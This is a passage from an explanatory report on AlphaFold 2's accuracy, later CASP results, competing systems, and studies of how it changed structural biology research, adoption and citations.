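| Prediction, pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Prediction, pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Even the most confident predictions thus had about twice the error that flexibility would explain. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed clearly from the deposited model and 7% definitely contradicted the map. The true error rate probably lies between those figures. The corresponding figures for the pairs of crystals were 6% and 2%. Of 733 functionally important residues that the original publications mentioned by name, 53 (also 7%) contradicted the map.

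An error of 1 Å hardly matters to someone tracing how two distantly related proteins evolved, but it can mislead someone fitting a drug molecule into a pocket. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming the details by experiment. The overall error rate for human proteins should be higher than in their sample, because 86% of the sample's residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins.

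The predictions are still accurate enough to help with the experiments that test them. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that crystallographers have used the predictions to solve structures that every starting model from the PDB had failed to solve.

### Later rounds of CASP

CASP has continued to test AlphaFold 2 and its successors. For single proteins, the best predictions improved slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most now match the experimental structure to within experimental uncertainty. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors did not miss any folds. The remaining inaccurate predictions are mainly of large proteins. Of the 21 cases in which the best prediction scored below 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 residues.

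AlphaFold 2 was still competitive in 2024. A public server that runs it had the same median score on single proteins as AlphaFold 3, but it failed more often, scoring over 10 points lower on seven of the 54 targets. Most groups in CASP16 used some version of AlphaFold, and the best did slightly better than AlphaFold alone, mainly by using better multiple sequence alignments and more sampling.

Predictions of protein complexes improved enormously at CASP15, when groups adapted AlphaFold 2 to them, but less at CASP16. Antibodies bound to their targets remain the hardest common case, probably because the two proteins did not evolve together, so the MSA contains no information about where they touch. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of complexes were highly challenging, particularly those with antibodies, and that each group predicted only about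 a quarter of these correctly. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes the 2024 results as a possible "performance plateau" and makes immune complexes a separate category.

The first results of CASP17 came out at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best structure. The announced rankings don't show whether accuracy has risen since 2024.

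### Alternative shapes, bound molecules and disorder

Many proteins change shape as they work, but AlphaFold 2 is designed to predict one dominant structure. Users have sometimes obtained a second shape by altering the MSA or the seed, but the network may have memorized that shape from the PDB. This is hard to check without DeepMind's exact training data. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* instead used OpenFold's published list of training structures. It examined fold-switching proteins, which rearrange much of their structure, and found both shapes of every one in the list. Many of them were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data too, although its cut-off was more than three years earlier than OpenFold's.

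Bryant and Noé retrained the network with alternative shapes deliberately left out, and the resulting version, CFold, allows a more direct test. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review from January 2026, reports that CFold predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly. Its successes involved small or moderate changes, such as one domain turning relative to another, and it consistently failed on fold-switching proteins. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025) also uses CFold and attributes some of AlphaFold 2's apparent successes to its training set. At CASP16, five of ten targets with several distinct shapes were partial successes, but only one gave an accurate structure for a previously unknown shape.

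Unlike AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 models bound molecules. At CASP16 it placed small molecules with a median error of just over 1 Å, better than any competing group. By the organisers' stricter standard, about half of its predictions were therefore accurate enough to guide a chemist's choice of the next compound. Most of these cases were fairly easy because the PDB already held similar complexes. Methods were much worse at predicting how tightly a molecule binds, and giving them the experimental structure did not help.

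Disordered regions have no single stable shape. A low pLDDT often correctly indicates disorder, but the atomic positions predicted for those regions mean little. A useful prediction would describe the range of shapes and how often each occurs. CASP16 set this task for a flexible link of just six residues between two domains of a bacterial protein, and none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.

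### Progress without the AlphaFold team

Researchers outside DeepMind now build leading systems of their own. In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in San Francisco, released ESMFold2 as fully open source, along with a free atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that the atlas has over 800 million more entries than the AlphaFold database, many of them for proteins from microbes in soil and seawater. In Biohub's tests, ESMFold2 was more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on complexes, including antibodies with their targets.

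The atlas's larger size does not necessarily make it more reliable. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, who helped DeepMind with its sequence databases, wants to know how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very unlike those already known, which was a weakness of the first ESMFold. Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT thinks the atlas supplements the AlphaFold database rather than replacing it.

John Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was leaving DeepMind for the AI company Anthropic, and at the end of July the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. Randolph reported in August, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that other members had moved to Isomorphic Labs or to other projects at Google, many of them more than a year earlier. The AlphaFold database and prediction server remain available.

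John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that the team's break-up was "not surprising". He thought DeepMind had chosen protein structure because success would be easy to measure, and had then succeeded. He added that how proteins change shape and bind other molecules is still not fully solved. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard Medical School, was not surprised by the break-up either. Randolph expects the loss of the team to affect the field less than it might first appear, because outsiders had already reproduced and extended much of the work.

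## How widely has AlphaFold 2 been used and cited, and what did it change?

Biologists can run DeepMind's code on their own computers, run the network in a web notebook called ColabFold, or look up an existing prediction in the AlphaFold database. The code suits computational groups that need many predictions, but it requires a GPU, hundreds of gigabytes of sequence data and some command-line skill.

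Sergey Ovchinnikov, Martin Steinegger and colleagues created ColabFold in 2021 for people without those resources. The user pastes a sequence into a notebook on Google Colab, which sends it to a server that searches for related sequences with the program MMseqs2 and returns an MSA. AlphaFold 2 then runs on one of Google's GPUs and predicts the structure. ColabFold's developers report that their search is 40 to 60 times as fast as the one in DeepMind's code. ColabFold is most useful for proteins that the database lacks, such as engineered ones.

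For most natural proteins, the database makes even this unnecessary. DeepMind and EMBL-EBI opened it on 22 July 2021 with about 350,000 structures, including nearly all human proteins. They added most of Swiss-Prot, a hand-curated catalogue of well-studied proteins, that December, and expanded the database to over 200 million structures in July 2022. By September 2026 it held over 260 million. In a fifth-anniversary post in November 2025, DeepMind said over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries had used the database, but did not explain how it distinguished researchers from other visitors to the free website.

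The code and the database appeared a week apart, so their effects are hard to separate. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) comes closest, by comparing research on chains of fewer than 15 residues, which the database left out, with research on slightly longer chains. After 2021, research on the longer chains grew about 14 times relative to research on the shorter ones. But the confidence interval for 2024 alone runs from 2 to 200 times, so the comparison shows little more than that the effect was positive.

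### Adoption and trust

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) matched 245,396 PDB entries to their papers and found that 20.5% of experimental structures deposited in 2024 came with a paper that cites AlphaFold 2. The share was 38.7% for cryo-electron microscopy and 20.2% for X-ray crystallography. Nearly all structures come from these two methods, so the overall share should be further above the X-ray figure. The percentages probably have different denominators. Adoption rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

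Cryo-electron microscopy has the higher share probably because it often produces a somewhat blurred map of a large complex. Researchers must then fit atomic models of the component proteins into this map, and AlphaFold 2 can supply a model for a component whose structure nobody has solved.

In a survey of structural biologists, only 6% of respondents said they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation always or most of the time, while 42% said usually not and 29% said never. The survey appears in a later version of Hill and Stein's paper and is quoted in *What Was AlphaFold?*, a critical blog post by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a group of American university teachers. The post treats the 6% as the share who usually trust AlphaFold 2's results, but the question was only about skipping validation. A biologist can rely on a prediction to plan an experiment and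 still want to run it, which is reasonable when about 10% of very confidently predicted residues are more than 2 Å out of place.

Other uses require less precision. EMBL's *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications* describes tests by researchers from 18 institutes in 11 countries. For the applications they explored, predictions were as good as experimental structures, as long as users paid attention to the confidence scores.

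### Using a prediction to solve an experimental structure

In X-ray crystallography, a crystal of the protein scatters a beam of X-rays into a pattern of spots. Each spot corresponds to a wave with an amplitude (its height) and a phase (the position of its peaks). The sum of all the waves gives the density of electrons in the crystal, and so the positions of the atoms:

ρ(r) = (1/V) × Σₕ |F(h)| cos(2πh·r − φ(h))

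Here ρ(r) is the density at point r, V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and |F(h)| and φ(h) are the amplitude and phase of wave h. The brightness of a spot gives the amplitude, but the detector cannot record the phase, which researchers also need to calculate the map.

The usual solution, molecular replacement, takes initial phases from a similar structure. A program rotates and shifts that structure inside the repeating unit until the pattern it would produce best matches the measured one. It then calculates phases from the placed structure and combines them with the measured amplitudes to make a first map. Researchers correct the structure where it disagrees with the map, calculate better phases from it and repeat.

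Molecular replacement usually requires a starting structure that shares at least 30% of its sequence with the new protein. Before 2021 that structure almost always came from an earlier experiment, so the method was least useful for proteins with no similar known structure. Researchers can now start from an AlphaFold 2 prediction, usually after removing the residues with a low pLDDT. Errors in the prediction matter less here than in other uses, because the measured data can reveal them.

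Hill and Stein traced this change in 46,570 crystal structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. Among proteins with no detectable relative in the PDB, just under 50% of structures relied on molecular replacement before AlphaFold 2's release, and the share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. Among proteins with close relatives, the share was already above 90% and rose by only five to seven points. The gap between the two groups began to close only after the release, which makes another cause unlikely. By early 2024, over half of the molecular replacement structures without a sufficiently similar experimental structure started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those that had one. According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, the later version of the paper reports that laboratory researchers now spend 40% of their time on structure determination, down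 from 47%.

### Did laboratories solve more structures?

The number of new experimental structures deposited each quarter stayed level or rose slightly after July 2021. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 deposited between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out COVID-19 proteins and batches of near-identical structures. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not merely finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing papers on experimental structures at about the same rate. These counts have no control group, so they cannot show how many structures laboratories would have solved without AlphaFold 2.

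In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) calculated the share of residues that AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence in each of 530,495 proteins. They tested whether structure depositions changed more after the release for proteins with a high share, adjusting for earlier differences such as the number of known relatives. Total depositions rose by 41% for a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, relative to one with no high-confidence residues, and follow-up structures of proteins already in the PDB rose by 64%.

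The 41% relative rise could have occurred without any change in the total number of structures. If laboratories had deposited 100 structures of well-predicted proteins and 100 of poorly predicted ones before the release, and 117 and 83 afterwards, the total would still be 200, but the ratio between the groups would have risen by 41%. There is some evidence against such a shift towards well-predicted proteins. It should have raised the average confidence score of newly solved proteins, but Hill and Stein found that this score fell by about one point. They also cite Jerry Qian's *AI in the Lab* (2026), which found that structural biologists moved away from the best-predicted proteins within narrow classes.

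The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, produced the report *AI in Science* with support from DeepMind. In it, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than the baseline for structural biology. The increase was larger than for researchers who adopted other leading new methods, so general enthusiasm for new tools is unlikely to explain all of it.

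Adopters may still differ from other researchers in ways that affect their output. Yu (2026) found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to successfully incorporate AlphaFold 2 into their research. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, but this cannot account for researchers who adopt AlphaFold 2 because they are about to start an ambitious project.

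Even if AlphaFold 2 caused the whole difference, it would have raised the total number of structures by only about 7%, assuming adopters produce 20.5% of structures and would have produced about a third fewer without it. An increase of that size would be hard to see in Hill and Stein's quarterly counts.

### Did they turn to new proteins?

The studies disagree more about which proteins laboratories choose. Sun and colleagues grouped proteins into clusters with at least 70% sequence identity and counted a structure as novel if no structure in its cluster had been deposited more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold 2, the share of novel structures in an average project fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after the release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. The change was concentrated in proteins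 whose structures AlphaFold 2 predicts with confidence and in papers that cite it.

Mohnen and Gans found no rise in structures of previously unsolved proteins. These structures were more often of proteins closely related to ones already solved, while new sequence families and new folds became less common. Laboratories instead produced more structures of already solved proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules. Mohnen and Gans argue that a good prediction makes it less valuable to measure the same fold by experiment, but cheaper to study what the prediction leaves out. They worry that later prediction systems will therefore have less varied data to learn from.

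| Study | Comparison | What counts as new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | All deposits before and after July 2021 | No direct measure | Number of deposits almost unchanged |
| Sun and colleagues | Deposits after release against the earlier trend | No structure in the 70% cluster more than a year earlier | Decline in novelty halted |
| Mohnen and Gans | Well-predicted against poorly predicted proteins | First structure of the protein, and its distance from solved relatives | 41% more deposits, no rise in first structures |
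| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Adopters against other structural biologists | Unique structures and low similarity to known ones | 45 to 49% more deposits, with more unique structures |

Definitions account for part of the disagreement. If a protein's closest solved relative shares half its sequence, Sun and colleagues count the protein's first structure as novel because the relative falls outside the 70% cluster. Mohnen and Gans also count it as a first structure, but one close to existing knowledge, since proteins that share more than 30% of their sequence almost always have the same fold. If another laboratory deposits a second structure six months later, Sun and colleagues still call it novel, while Mohnen and Gans call it a follow-up.

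The choice of baseline probably matters more. Sun and colleagues found that novelty was level after 2021, which is fairly close to Mohnen and Gans's finding that first structures did not increase. Sun and colleagues report a gain because they assume that the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line, though they acknowledge that the reopening of laboratories after the pandemic may also have contributed. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins over the same years, so they don't need to extend a trend, but their method misses any effect that AlphaFold 2 had on well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins alike.

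Sun and colleagues found the clearest improvement among confidently predicted proteins, but Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures for that group. Neither the definitions nor the baselines fully explain this remaining conflict.

Like Sun and colleagues, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that adopters work on less familiar proteins and that their structures are of lower average quality. Sun and colleagues attributed the lower quality to poorer raw X-ray data. Among structures with equally good raw data, those from papers citing AlphaFold 2 fitted the data as well as the others, so adopters had probably chosen harder targets.

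### Research beyond protein structures

Most biologists who need a protein's structure do not determine it themselves. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for instance, knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that binds Bouncer, and further experiments confirmed it.

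To find out how common such cases are, Hill and Stein followed 546,646 Swiss-Prot proteins from 2017 to 2024. The 8% that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2 served as the control group, because a prediction added little to what biologists already knew about them. Research on the previously unsolved proteins, not counting papers that report structures, rose by 16 to 25% relative to the control group, depending on how they counted papers that cover several proteins. By 2024 the difference was 35 to 40%. When they also counted a protein as solved if a relative with at least 30% sequence identity had a structure, the average effect was 7 to 17%.

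These figures are relative, and the number of papers in the data fell for both groups after 2021. In the broadest count, Hill and Stein's estimates imply a fall of about 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones. This is probably because Swiss-Prot's curators, who read papers and link them to proteins by hand, had not caught up with recent work. If they handled papers on little-studied proteins first, the effect would look larger than it is.

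Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by using software to identify the genes named in 2.89 million papers. A language model picked out the papers that probably relied on structural information. In those papers, the share of genes without an experimental structure fell until 2021. By 2025 it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected from the trend in papers that did not use structures. The two studies therefore support each other, although both classify papers imperfectly.

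Early drug research shows no comparable shift so far. Hill and Stein used ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules bind to proteins. After the release, such tests on proteins with previously unsolved structures rose by 2% relative to those with solved structures. The 95% confidence interval implied by Hill and Stein's standard error runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so the effect could still be as large as the average one in basic research. ChEMBL also omits most tests that companies never publish.

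A delay would not be surprising, because biologists have to establish what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease before chemists invest in it as a drug target, and a structure alone does not show either. Hill told Kellogg Insight, in *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that automating any single task would not meaningfully speed it up.

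### DeepMind's summary of the Innovation Growth Lab study

DeepMind's anniversary post presents the Innovation Growth Lab's findings more favourably than the lab's own summary does. According to the post, researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more "novel experimental protein structures". In the lab's summary, the increase is 45 to 49% and covers all experimental structures, novel or not. The greater novelty of these researchers' work is a separate finding.

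DeepMind also reports that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite work that builds on AlphaFold 2. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson did find this for papers, but DeepMind omits that they found no increase for researchers. Researchers may be using AlphaFold 2 in papers that clinicians would have cited anyway. DeepMind also mentions that patents are more likely to cite such work, but not that the increase, 22.6 to 34.2%, was similar for other leading methods.

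DeepMind states that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research is aimed at understanding disease better. This figure does not show that AlphaFold 2 changed anything without the corresponding share for structural biology as a whole. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson estimated the change itself and found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 were 9.3% more likely to publish disease-related work.

### Citations

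The number of citations depends on the index. Crossref showed 40,279 citations of the July 2021 paper in a copy stored in April 2026, and Hill and Stein reported more than 47,000 from Google Scholar the same month. Crossref counts only references that publishers have submitted and that it can match to a registered paper, while Google Scholar searches the web and also picks up theses, preprints and some duplicates. Figures without a named index are hard to compare. For example, DeepMind reported more than 35,000 citations in late November 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported more than 40,000 three days later.

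Few papers of any age have as many citations as the AlphaFold 2 paper, but some have far more. In April 2025 *Nature* ranked the most cited papers of the twenty-first century. A Microsoft team's 2016 paper on image recognition came first, with over 100,000 citations in every index *Nature* consulted. That is at least 11,000 a year since it first appeared as a preprint, compared with about 8,500 a year for the AlphaFold 2 paper in Crossref.

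About 68% of the papers that cite AlphaFold 2 directly use the method, and the rest mention it as background. If the same share holds for the Crossref count, about 27,000 papers had used it by April 2026. Hill and Stein point out that many of the citations come from computer scientists and computational biologists who work on similar algorithms.

DeepMind's larger figure is more than 200,000 papers that incorporate elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. This matches the Innovation Growth Lab's estimate of 218,000 papers, most of which do not cite AlphaFold 2 themselves and are connected to it only through other papers that do.

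Citations can also understate use. EMBL-EBI encourages users of the model or the database to cite three AlphaFold papers, but by 2024 only about 2% of the protein papers in Hill and Stein's data cited any of them. Hill and Stein suspect that many users do not follow this guidance. A biologist who looks up a structure, gets an idea for an experiment and reports only the experiment may never mention AlphaFold 2.
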